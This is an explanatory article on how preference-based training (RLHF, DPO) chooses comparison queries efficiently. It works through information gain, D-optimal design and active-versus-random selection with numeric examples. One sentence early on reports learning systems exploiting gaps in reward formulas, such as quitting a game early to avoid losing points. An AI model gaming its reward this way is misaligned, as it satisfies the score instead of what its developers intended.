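# Query efficiency in preference elicitation: when a few well-chosen questions beat many random ones

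## Learning what people want by asking them to compare

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. In artificial intelligence, the question is usually a preference query, which asks a person to compare two options, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a moving robot, and pick the better one. From many answers, a system learns to predict which options people will prefer, and developers then train it to produce more of those. Because people answer slowly and their time costs money, query efficiency, or how much the system learns from each answer, matters a lot. Developers may be able to improve it by choosing questions carefully instead of at random.

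People can show a machine what they want by comparing two attempts at a task, which only requires them to recognise the better one. A more direct method is to write a reward function, a formula that scores the machine's behaviour, and let the machine learn to raise its score by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard such a formula is to write for a household robot or a car in city traffic. Learning systems also exploit gaps in formulas that look sound; some quit a game early to avoid losing points. Demonstrations don't require a formula, but they do require someone who can do the task well, and a system that learns by imitation has trouble performing better than the person it copies.

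People are bad at giving scores, even though a score out of ten would seem to carry more information than a choice between two options. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they preferred the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored each document against a written list of criteria, the better one scored higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half), and the scoring took more than twice as long. The lawyers' comparisons may partly reflect a preference for longer documents, since the researchers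 estimated that about two thirds of the margin over chance was associated with the better document also being longer.

### From one answer to a trained system

The method grew out of work that two groups began independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues later scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots. One of their robots, a single leg called Hopper, learned to do backflips, and its training illustrates how a person's answers shape a robot's behavior, step by step.

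A neural network called the policy controls the leg. Before training, it does nothing sensible. Software takes two clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. The software discards pairs that can't be compared and stores the other answers in a database. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these answers to give each moment of behaviour a number, so that the chosen clip tends to have the higher total. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward, and the changed policy produces new clips to compare. After 900 queries, which the researchers answered themselves in under an hour, Hopper did a backflip and landed upright, although nobody had written a reward formula for that movement.

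So few answers are enough because the reward model, once trained, can score any amount of new behaviour without human help. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

With language models, the options are written responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, set the pattern. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked several of its responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a reward model is only reliable for responses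 like those people have judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without such a restraint, the language model can drift towards wordy or repetitive text that scores well but that people dislike.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of options A and B. Then

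P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If A's reward is 2.2 higher, e^−2.2 is about 0.11 and the chance of choosing A is 1/1.11, about 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal how good an option is in absolute terms.

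Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model scores A 2.2 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.1 when the person chooses A and 2.3 when they choose B. A surprising answer therefore causes a much larger correction than an expected one, which suggests that some questions are more useful than others.

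The assumption is convenient but somewhat too simple. It implies that people almost never err when one option is far better, but real annotators make mistakes however large the difference is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 90% in the example to 86%. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators share the same rewards.

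### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers of language models can leave the reward model out. Their method, known by its initials as DPO, begins from the same trade-off as before: raise the reward, but pay a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. This trade-off has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

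r = β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The remaining formula predicts the person's choice from the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on the recorded choices.

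If β = 0.1 and training has made the chosen response ten times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected one a tenth as probable, their implied rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. The predicted chance that the person would choose as they did is then 61%. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest where the implied rewards still put the pair in the wrong order.

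### Why answers are scarce

Answers about short clips are easy to collect. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per query. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 answers would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing in the same Atari run. They concluded that further reducing human effort would bring diminishing returns.

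Comparing written text takes longer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each pair took annotators between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgement of helpfulness or harmlessness took just under a minute on average. Yang and colleagues recruited lawyers, who spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, which makes each answer worth between $4 and $32. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the rate for an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour.

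Much of this comes from length, since somebody has to read both options. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long responses. Simply choosing between the responses took 419 seconds on average. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI asked experts to rank three research reports written by AI systems. That took 45 to 50 minutes, several hundred times as long as comparing a pair of robot clips, and cost about $25 at the experts' average pay.

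The long judgements are also hard to make. CH-Wang and colleagues note that one response rarely beats another in every respect, so the annotator has to weigh strengths against faults. Their annotators reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts ranking research reports agreed with one another 55% of the time, with ties allowed. Among the lawyers, a judgement matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, but the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the documents, which must account for some of the disagreement.

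People do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases, though this is a small sample. The researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had called one response "much better". They excluded the "slightly better" pairs, which include many near-ties (pairs whose rewards are almost equal), because those judgments had proved too inconsistent.

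### Random and active selection

A developer who can ask only a fixed number of queries, called the budget, has to decide which ones to ask. Random selection draws queries by chance from a pool of candidates. Active selection uses the answers so far to choose each query or batch. It follows a selection rule, which scores the candidates with a formula and picks the highest.

*CoAct* (2026) compares random and selective querying for DPO. In each round, every method receives a batch from a pool of prompts without answers and may send a fixed number of them for judgement. The random method chooses them at random. The others prefer prompts for which the language model's possible responses vary most, or pairs whose order the model predicts with least confidence. Training is otherwise the same. Christiano and colleagues, who used a reward model, unlike DPO, trained an ensemble of three on different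 resamplings of the same human judgements. Disagreement among the three suggests what those judgements have not yet settled. For every pair of clips a person would see, the software drew ten candidate pairs, and it kept those on which the three predictions differed most.

A comparison with random selection is hard to interpret without knowing the pool it draws from. In the Hopper experiments, a random query was still a pair of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, so even the random method asked about what the robot was currently doing. Random selection is a much weaker baseline when the pool is full of duplicates and obvious mismatches. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises this issue for language models, where a pool of fresh responses from a capable model may already be so good that a selection rule can add little.

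Most selection rules determine which options to compare, but a designer can also choose when to ask and whom to ask. The designer can collect all the answers before the policy starts to learn, or keep collecting them as it changes, so that people judge on-policy options, meaning those that the current policy produces. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat their cycle in this way, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only learned by imitation. To account for differences between people, Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward difference by a number for each annotator's reliability. At a reliability of 1, a difference of 2.2 gives the 90% worked out above; at 0.5, the same pair gives 75%, and the answer is less informative. A selection rule can then score combinations of a question and a person.

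It is easy to confuse the effects of which questions are asked and when they are asked. If the active method asks throughout training while the random one asks everything at the start, a better result may be due to timing alone. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by testing separate variants, one with random queries spread over all of training and one with queries only at the beginning.

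### The claim

The claim for active selection is that chosen queries yield a better reward model or policy than the same number of random ones, or that they reach a given level of performance with fewer answers. A fair test has to use the same pool of queries, the same people and the same training procedure for both methods.

A rule for selecting comparisons might improve a reward model's predictions without improving the policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can predict new comparisons well and still fail on the unusual outputs that a policy produces when trained to maximize reward. The choice between improving the reward model and improving the policy hardly arises with DPO, because the policy also makes the predictions.

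The claim can also be true for one goal and false for another, even with the same person and the same pool. Suppose someone is choosing among ten flats. If the goal is to find the best one, a good rule soon drops the flats that keep losing and uses the remaining questions to compare the two or three contenders. If the goal is to predict how this person would choose between any two of the ten, those questions reveal little about the order of the lower-ranked flats, and questions drawn at random from all the pairs could well work better.

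Christiano and colleagues reported that their own rule for choosing queries, disagreement within the ensemble, performed worse than random queries on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation. Many researchers have since proposed better-founded rules, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists about a dozen recent papers on actively collecting preferences, some of them specifically for DPO.

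## How the value of a question is calculated

A selection rule scores each candidate query before the person answers it. Most rules estimate how much the answer would reduce the system's uncertainty about the person's preferences. Others estimate how much the answer would improve a decision that depends on those preferences, which can lead to quite different questions.

### Entropy and expected information gain

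Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If a system gives option A a chance p of winning a comparison, the entropy of the answer is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for a question with two answers. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47 bits, and at p = 0.99 only 0.08.

The same formula applies to beliefs about the person. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and the system thinks they care mostly about either a short commute or low rent. If both hypotheses are equally likely, the system's uncertainty is 1 bit. If an answer makes it 90% sure of one of them, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the answer provided 0.53 bits of information. Since the system doesn't know the answer in advance, the rule averages the fall in uncertainty over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This average is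 the expected information gain.

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) introduced the measure for scientific experiments in general, drawing on Claude Shannon's information theory. The measure requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to each hypothesis before the experiment. Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure, and *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) lists the design of experiments among the measure's uses.

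Calculating it directly is expensive. Every possible setting of a reward model's parameters is a hypothesis, and the system would have to work out its new beliefs for each possible answer to each candidate query. With 10,000 candidate pairs, that means 20,000 updates to choose one question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using an equivalent formula:

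expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each hypothesis.

For the first term, the system averages the hypotheses' predictions and takes the entropy of the result. For the second, it takes the entropy of each hypothesis's prediction and averages the results. Both terms use the system's current beliefs, so it doesn't need to simulate any updates.

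Suppose flat A is expensive but near the station, and flat B is cheap but far away. A person who cares about commuting would choose A 90% of the time, and one who cares about rent would choose it 10% of the time. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone the entropy is 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, the same as before. Other pairs of flats would give other results:

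| Chance of choosing A, hypothesis 1 | Chance of choosing A, hypothesis 2 | Predicted chance | Entropy of predicted answer (bits) | Average entropy under each hypothesis (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A question is useful when the two hypotheses make different predictions about the answer, and most useful when both predictions are confident. If both hypotheses predict the same probability, whether 50% or 90%, the answer fits them equally well and teaches nothing about which is right. At 50%, the answer is therefore completely unpredictable but still uninformative.

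A simpler rule, entropy sampling, picks the query whose predicted answer is closest to 50%. It can't distinguish a pair that separates the hypotheses from a pair that everyone finds equally good. Houlsby and colleagues demonstrated this problem on an artificial classification task with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy sampling performed poorly there, and so did a rule that picked the points on which a committee of models was most evenly split. On a task without noise, entropy sampling was equivalent to the full measure, since the second term is then zero. It also did as well as the full measure on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that these contained little noise.

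Human preferences are noisy, since people often contradict their own earlier choices. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found in simulation that noise increased the advantage of active over random querying. It argues that the information-gain rule helps because it separates model uncertainty, which more answers could remove, from randomness in the answers themselves.

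### The Fisher information of a comparison

A reward model with continuous weights has infinitely many hypotheses, so designers often use an approximation. They describe each option by a list of numbers called features, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. For a flat, the features might be rent and commuting time, and the unknown weights say how much the person cares about each. Write x for the features of A minus the features of B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison contributes

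Fisher information = p(1 − p) × x xᵀ.

Here x xᵀ, the outer product, is a square table of the products of every pair of entries in x, including each entry with itself. If the flats differ by 2 units of rent and −1 unit of commuting time, the table has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The 4 and the 1 measure what the answer reveals about each weight separately. The −2 appears because a single answer depends on both weights and can't fully separate them.

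The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, links this factor to precision through the Cramér–Rao bound, under which the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than the inverse of the total information. For a single weight and options whose features differ by 1, a hundred comparisons at p = 0.5 give 25 units of information, so the standard error is at least 0.2. A hundred at p = 0.9 give 9 units, so the standard error is at least 0.33. Matching the information from the first hundred would take about 278 comparisons at p = 0.9.

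The p(1 − p) factor favours near-ties, but the outer product favours options with very different features, which usually have different rewards too. Even with only one feature, the most informative question isn't an even split. If the true weight is 1, a feature difference of d gives d² × p(1 − p) units of information. At d = 0 the options are identical, so the information is zero even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum. The information rises to 0.20 at d = 1 and peaks at about 0.44 when d is 2.4, where the person would choose the better option 92% of the time. By d = 5 it has fallen to 0.17 because the answer is almost certain.

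Two options with several features can differ a lot and still be close in reward. For example, the advantages of the flat near the station and the cheap flat far away roughly cancel. The person's choice between them shows how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend training language reward models on pairs that combine varied feature differences with moderate reward differences. They compare a pair with an obvious winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

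### D-optimal design

Each comparison contributes a matrix of information, and these matrices are added together. Choosing the best set of comparisons requires reducing the total to a single number, and D-optimal design uses its determinant. The remaining uncertainty about the weights can be pictured as an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where the uncertainty is greater. Maximising the determinant minimises the ellipsoid's volume, according to Stanford's glossary.

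When a system adds one comparison at a time, the gain has a short formula:

gain = ln(1 + p(1 − p) × xᵀΣx),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the system's current uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the variance is 0.1 for the rent weight and 1 for the commute weight, with no correlation between them. Two candidate queries both have p = 0.5. One pair of flats differs by 2 units in rent only, the other by 2 units in commute only. The rent query gains ln(1 + 0.25 × 4 × 0.1), or 0.10, and the commute query gains ln 2, or 0.69. After someone answers the commute query, the variance of that weight falls to 0.5, and a repeat would gain only 0.41. The determinant therefore discourages repetition without any separate rule against it.

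Other criteria summarise the information differently. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal design improves the estimate in the direction the system knows least about. Shen and colleagues preferred the determinant because they could calculate it without inverting the information matrix or specifying in advance which options the model would have to judge.

There is also a theoretical reason for maximising the determinant. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960. If the information from a query depends only on its features, the mix of queries that maximises the determinant, and so minimises the ellipsoid's volume, also minimises the largest prediction variance over all candidates. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the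 theorem to questions that show people a list of options.

For comparisons, however, the information also depends on p, and p depends on the weights the system is trying to learn. Shen and colleagues therefore use the current model's prediction of p. Early in training this prediction may be far off, so the rule may use queries on pairs that the model wrongly predicts to be close.

Finding the best set of queries for a fixed budget is a hard combinatorial problem. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the logarithm of the determinant has a property that allows an efficient approximation. A common shortcut is to choose the best next query, add it and repeat. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) uses a one-step rule of this kind and explains that the rule is not D-optimal in the classical sense.

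Some designers aim directly for variety. When people choose between lotteries, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) suggests selecting queries so that the differences between their lotteries point in directions as unlike each other as possible, ideally at right angles. It also shows a drawback of modeling the person in more detail, since each added parameter creates a direction about which the existing answers may give no information.

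D-optimal design and expected information gain are closely related. If the system's beliefs about the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, so reducing the determinant also reduces the entropy. For neural networks, Shen and colleagues apply the method to the last layer only, treating its inputs as the features, and acknowledge that this depends on the earlier layers producing informative features. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

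### When information changes a decision

Lindley's measure was for problems where the aim is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. A system that elicits preferences often does have a decision to make, such as which flat to recommend. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, therefore choose questions by their expected value of information:

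expected value of information = expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer − expected utility of the best recommendation now.

Suppose the system must recommend flat C or flat D to the person from the earlier example, and both hypotheses are still equally likely. C is worth 9 to someone who cares about commuting and 7 to someone who cares about rent. D is worth 4 and 6 respectively. C is better under either hypothesis, so the system would recommend it whatever the answer. A question that revealed which hypothesis is true would therefore have an expected value of zero, even though its answer would provide a full bit of information.

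Suppose the owner of D lowers the rent, which raises D's utility to 9 for a person who cares about rent. C now has an average utility of 8 and D has 6.5, so the system would recommend C if it asked no further questions. If it asks the question that provides 0.53 bits, either answer makes it 90% sure of the hypothesis that the answer supports. If the answer supports commuting, C has an expected utility of 8.8. If it supports rent, D has 8.5 and C has 7.2, so the system recommends D. The average over the two answers is 8.65, which is 0.65 more than the 8 expected without the question, so the question's value is 0.65. Before the rent changed, the same question provided the same number of bits but had a value of zero.

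Vendrov and colleagues argue that often only a small part of the available information matters to the decision. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) likewise argues that a system can make a good choice, sometimes the best one, without knowing a person's preferences completely. The expected value of information can also determine when to stop asking. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggests stopping when this value falls below a set level or below the cost of another interaction. The conversational recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) stops asking and makes a recommendation when the value of the best available question is too low.

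Calculating this value takes a lot of computation when there are many options. A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion possible pairs, and for each pair the system must find the best recommendation after either answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking every pair. They let the features of imaginary items vary continuously, adjust them to increase the value of the question, and then substitute the nearest real items.

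Looking only one question ahead can also miss useful questions, as *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out. Suppose that, in the example of flats C and D after the rent cut, each answer points to the right hypothesis only 70% of the time. After one answer that points to rent, C has an expected utility of 7.6 and D has 7.5. The system would still recommend C, so the question has no value by itself. Two such answers in a row would change the recommendation, and asking both questions is worth about 0.27, but a rule that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. Planning the whole sequence would solve the problem, but *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* calls such a plan very difficult to compute.

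Houlsby and colleagues prefer information gain for a different reason, namely that a designer may not know in advance what decisions the model will have to support. In their classification experiments, their rule did about as well as the best of the decision-based methods, even though those methods had access to the test points and needed much more computation. This is good evidence for using information gain when a model has to be accurate over a whole dataset. It is weaker evidence for using it to recommend a single item, where most of the dataset may be irrelevant.

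*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes a rule in between. Different reward weights can lead a robot to behave in exactly the same way, so answers that separate those weights are wasted. The rule therefore gives no value to separating them and values a question by how much its answer would reveal about whatever aspect of behaviour the designer wants to get right.

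Questions can also differ in how much time or effort they take. If one comparison gives 0.5 bits and takes a minute, and another gives 0.6 bits and takes three, the first gives two and a half times as much information per minute. *QUIVER* (2026) accounts for such differences by dividing the expected improvement from each action by its cost. For preference queries, it uses the expected reduction in entropy as a stand-in for better decisions. This is convenient, but it brings back the problem of counting information that doesn't change the decision.

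### Choosing a question step by step

The system generates candidate questions, estimates its uncertainty, scores the candidates and picks one or more to put to a person. It then updates its model and repeats the process. In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, each round began with 500 prompts, each with ten responses. This gave 45 possible pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in all. The selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 of these, depending on the experiment. A published reward model served as the simulated annotator, and the researchers retrained their own model on all the answers collected so far.

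#### Generating candidates

A rule can only pick from the queries in its pool. If all ten responses to a prompt are nearly the same, every pair has a small feature difference and every score is low, so the highest-scoring query may be hardly better than a random one. In the extreme case, shown in Stanford's slides, comparing an option with itself gets the lowest possible information-gain score.

The pool can come from existing records or from new behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) chooses pairs of clips from existing recordings, which avoids running the robot again. However, no rule can then select questions about behaviour missing from the recordings.

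#### Estimating uncertainty

The system must identify which predictions are still uncertain. Bayesian methods maintain a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions, and update it after each answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) defines expected information gain by averaging predictions over a distribution of reward-model parameters. The exact posterior for a large neural network takes too much computation, so designers commonly train an ensemble and treat each member as one hypothesis, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to obtain slightly different predictions.

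These substitutes can be poor. The members of an ensemble learn from the same answers, so they may all make the same mistake, and a rule based on their disagreement will then miss it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested an ensemble on real human comparisons and found no significant benefit from active selection. On artificial data with a known amount of noise, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its actual error, though larger ensembles did somewhat better. The paper gives this weak correlation as the likely reason active selection failed.

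All the hypotheses may also be wrong, and choosing questions carefully can't make up for a model that is unable to represent the answers. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the simulated person's preferences were not linear. A linear reward model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, but a more flexible model kept improving under the same selection rule.

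The estimates are usually least reliable at the start. Houlsby and colleagues found that their method sometimes did badly on its first few queries, possibly because the model overfitted the little data it had. They suggest picking these queries at random.

#### Scoring the candidates

Once it has an ensemble, the system can calculate expected information gain by treating the members as equally likely hypotheses. Ensemble disagreement, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, takes less computation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* measures disagreement by how much the members' estimates of reward differ. A rule based on the variance of these estimates can choose the less informative query. Suppose three members estimate that A's reward exceeds B's by 3, 5 and 10. All three are at least 95% sure that the person will choose A, so the answer would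 provide only about 0.02 bits of information. If their estimates are −1, 0 and 1, the variance is one-thirteenth as large, but the members disagree about which option the person will choose, and the answer would provide about 0.11 bits.

Thompson sampling is a different approach, suited to finding good options. The system picks one ensemble member at random and chooses the option that member rates highest. To form a comparison, it can do this twice and pair the two winners, drawing again if they are the same. If eight out of ten members rate A highest, A has an 80% chance of being chosen on each draw. Options that no member rates highest are never chosen, so the method is better suited to finding the best of ten flats than to ranking all ten. Stanford's course places Thompson sampling among methods for obtaining high reward under uncertainty, whereas the course uses D-optimal design and information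 gain to learn the preferences themselves.

#### Picking a batch

Asking people one question at a time is slow, so systems often pick a batch for several people to answer at the same time. Choosing the questions with the highest individual scores can fill the batch with near-duplicates. The question that separates the two kinds of flat-hunter is worth 0.53 bits, but a second copy adds only 0.21, for a total of 0.74, because the first answer has already removed much of the uncertainty. A slightly lower-scoring question about something else, such as how much the person values a garden, could easily add more than the second copy.

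One solution is to score the batch as a whole. The BatchBALD rule calculates how much information all the answers would provide together, so a question that repeats another adds little to the score. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) found that BatchBALD can still fail to separate model uncertainty from randomness in the answers. The paper proposes working from the predicted probabilities, which reflect only model uncertainty, and reports better results and faster calculation.

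The determinant in D-optimal design also favours variety, but there are too many possible batches to search through. Shen and colleagues approximate the best one by estimating how much removing each pair would lower the determinant for the whole pool, then keeping the pairs with the largest effect. This can exclude a pair because the pool contains many others like it, even if none of those ends up in the batch.

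#### Asking and updating

All these scores assume that people will answer as the model of choice predicts. If people find a finely balanced comparison confusing, for example, their answers will provide less information than its score suggests.

After each batch, the system retrains the reward model and recalculates the scores, since the question that scored highest before may now have an obvious answer. Shen and colleagues found that their D-optimal rules worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, but the other rules showed no clear pattern. Their retraining took a few minutes for 10,000 answers because they trained only a small network on features that a language model had already produced.

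The system also has to account for what it learned in earlier rounds. The basic D-optimal rule in Shen and colleagues' experiments scored each batch by its own information alone, so it could choose pairs much like those in the previous batch. Another version added the information from earlier answers before calculating the determinant. In these experiments, both versions did better than the other rules.

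## How much a sequence of chosen questions can save

A selection rule scores questions one at a time or in batches, but a developer cares about the total number of answers needed. That total is easiest to calculate when only one number is unknown. Suppose a system wants to learn how much extra rent someone would pay to live near the station. Each question offers a choice between a flat near the station, at an extra monthly rent between $0 and $1,024, and a cheaper flat farther away. The person chooses the nearer flat if the extra rent is below a certain threshold and the cheaper one if it is above. Assume for now that they never make a mistake.

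### Halving the range

The first question sets the extra rent at $512, and either answer rules out half the range. The next question sets it at $256 or $768, depending on the first answer. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions locate the threshold to within $1, or 1/1,024 of the range. No method can do better on average, because each answer provides at most one bit and distinguishing 1,024 equally likely intervals takes ten bits.

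A system that has to write all its questions in advance can't use earlier answers to narrow the range. It does best by spacing them evenly, at every whole dollar from $1 to $1,023, which takes 1,023 questions. Prices drawn at random from the whole range do worse because they leave uneven gaps, and the threshold is more likely to lie in a wide gap than a narrow one. After n random questions, the gap around the threshold has an expected width of 2/(n + 2) of the range. Reducing that to 1/1,024 takes 2,046 questions.

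Spacing the questions evenly, which requires no answers in advance, reduces the number needed from 2,046 to 1,023, and choosing each question based on earlier answers reduces it further to 10. If even spacing is enough, a developer can write the whole list at the start and send it to many annotators at once. Adapting saves more questions as the target gets stricter, since locating the threshold to within 50 cents takes one more halving question but twice as many evenly spaced ones.

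### When answers are noisy

Suppose the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, whatever the price. Ordinary halving now usually fails, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the threshold, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%. Each answer still provides up to 0.53 bits, so getting ten bits takes at least 19 questions, about twice as many as before.

In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008), Castro and Nowak describe a version of halving that tolerates wrong answers. The system first treats every price as equally likely to be the threshold and asks about the median. With a 10% error rate, it then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer supports by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2, and asks about the new median. It never rules out a price, so later answers can correct a mistake. For a closely related method that is easier to analyse,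 the chance of missing the right dollar after n questions is at most 1,024 × 0.8ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% after 45 questions, and doubling the precision adds only about three more.

Real mistakes are rarely so evenly distributed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person answers almost at random when the two options are nearly equal, so the answers get noisier as the system closes in on the threshold. Suppose the system measures price in units of reward and knows the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Each answer then gives p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the threshold, with a maximum of 0.25 at a tie. (The best question was some way from a tie when the unknown was a weight, but here the weight is known and only the location of the tie is missing.) Even if every question is at the tie, n answers leave a standard error of at least 2/√n. A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers,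 and 0.05 takes 1,600.

If questions are chosen without looking at the answers and spread evenly over reward differences from −10 to 10, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.05, and a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,000 answers. Asking questions near the tie takes about a fifth as many, though with either method an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. The system must first find roughly where the tie is, but that takes few questions because answers far from it are almost certain.

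The factor of five depends on how many of the pool's questions have obvious answers. If the reward differences ran from −50 to 50, the factor would be 25, and if they ran from −2 to 2, it would be only 1.3.

*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) derives a general version of this for classification. It finds that the saving from asking about the least certain cases instead of random ones is within a small constant factor of 1 divided by the model's eventual error rate. In the pool from −10 to 10, even a perfect model would mispredict about 7% of answers, which gives 1/0.07, or 14, roughly three times the true saving of five. Error rates tend to be higher for human preferences. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their own choices. If their two answers to each question were independent, no model could predict more than about 80%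 of them, so the estimated saving would be at most about 1/0.2, or five.

Castro and Nowak obtain a larger saving because they don't assume that the system knows the curve. They assume only limits on how quickly the choice probability moves away from 50% near the threshold. For a curve that crosses 50% at a steady slope, as the Bradley–Terry curve does, they find that the excess risk (the added chance of mispredicting a choice compared with the best possible predictor) falls in proportion to 1/n with chosen questions and 1/n^(2/3) with random ones. Few random questions fall near the threshold, and a system that doesn't know the curve can't use distant answers to locate it, as a system that knows the curve can.

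The table shows roughly what it costs to locate the threshold ten times as precisely.

| How the person answers | Chosen questions | Random questions from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 3 or 4 more | 10 times as many |
| Wrongly 10% of the time, at any price | about 10 more | 10 times as many |
| Almost at random near the threshold, known curve | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
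| Almost at random near the threshold, unknown curve | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

The flatter the curve is at the threshold, the smaller the advantage of chosen questions over random ones. For a very flat curve, Castro and Nowak find almost the same rate for both, since no answer clearly shows where the threshold is. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) adds that Castro and Nowak's improved rate depends on knowing certain properties of the noise beforehand. Earlier results for noisy answers had shown at most a constant-factor saving.

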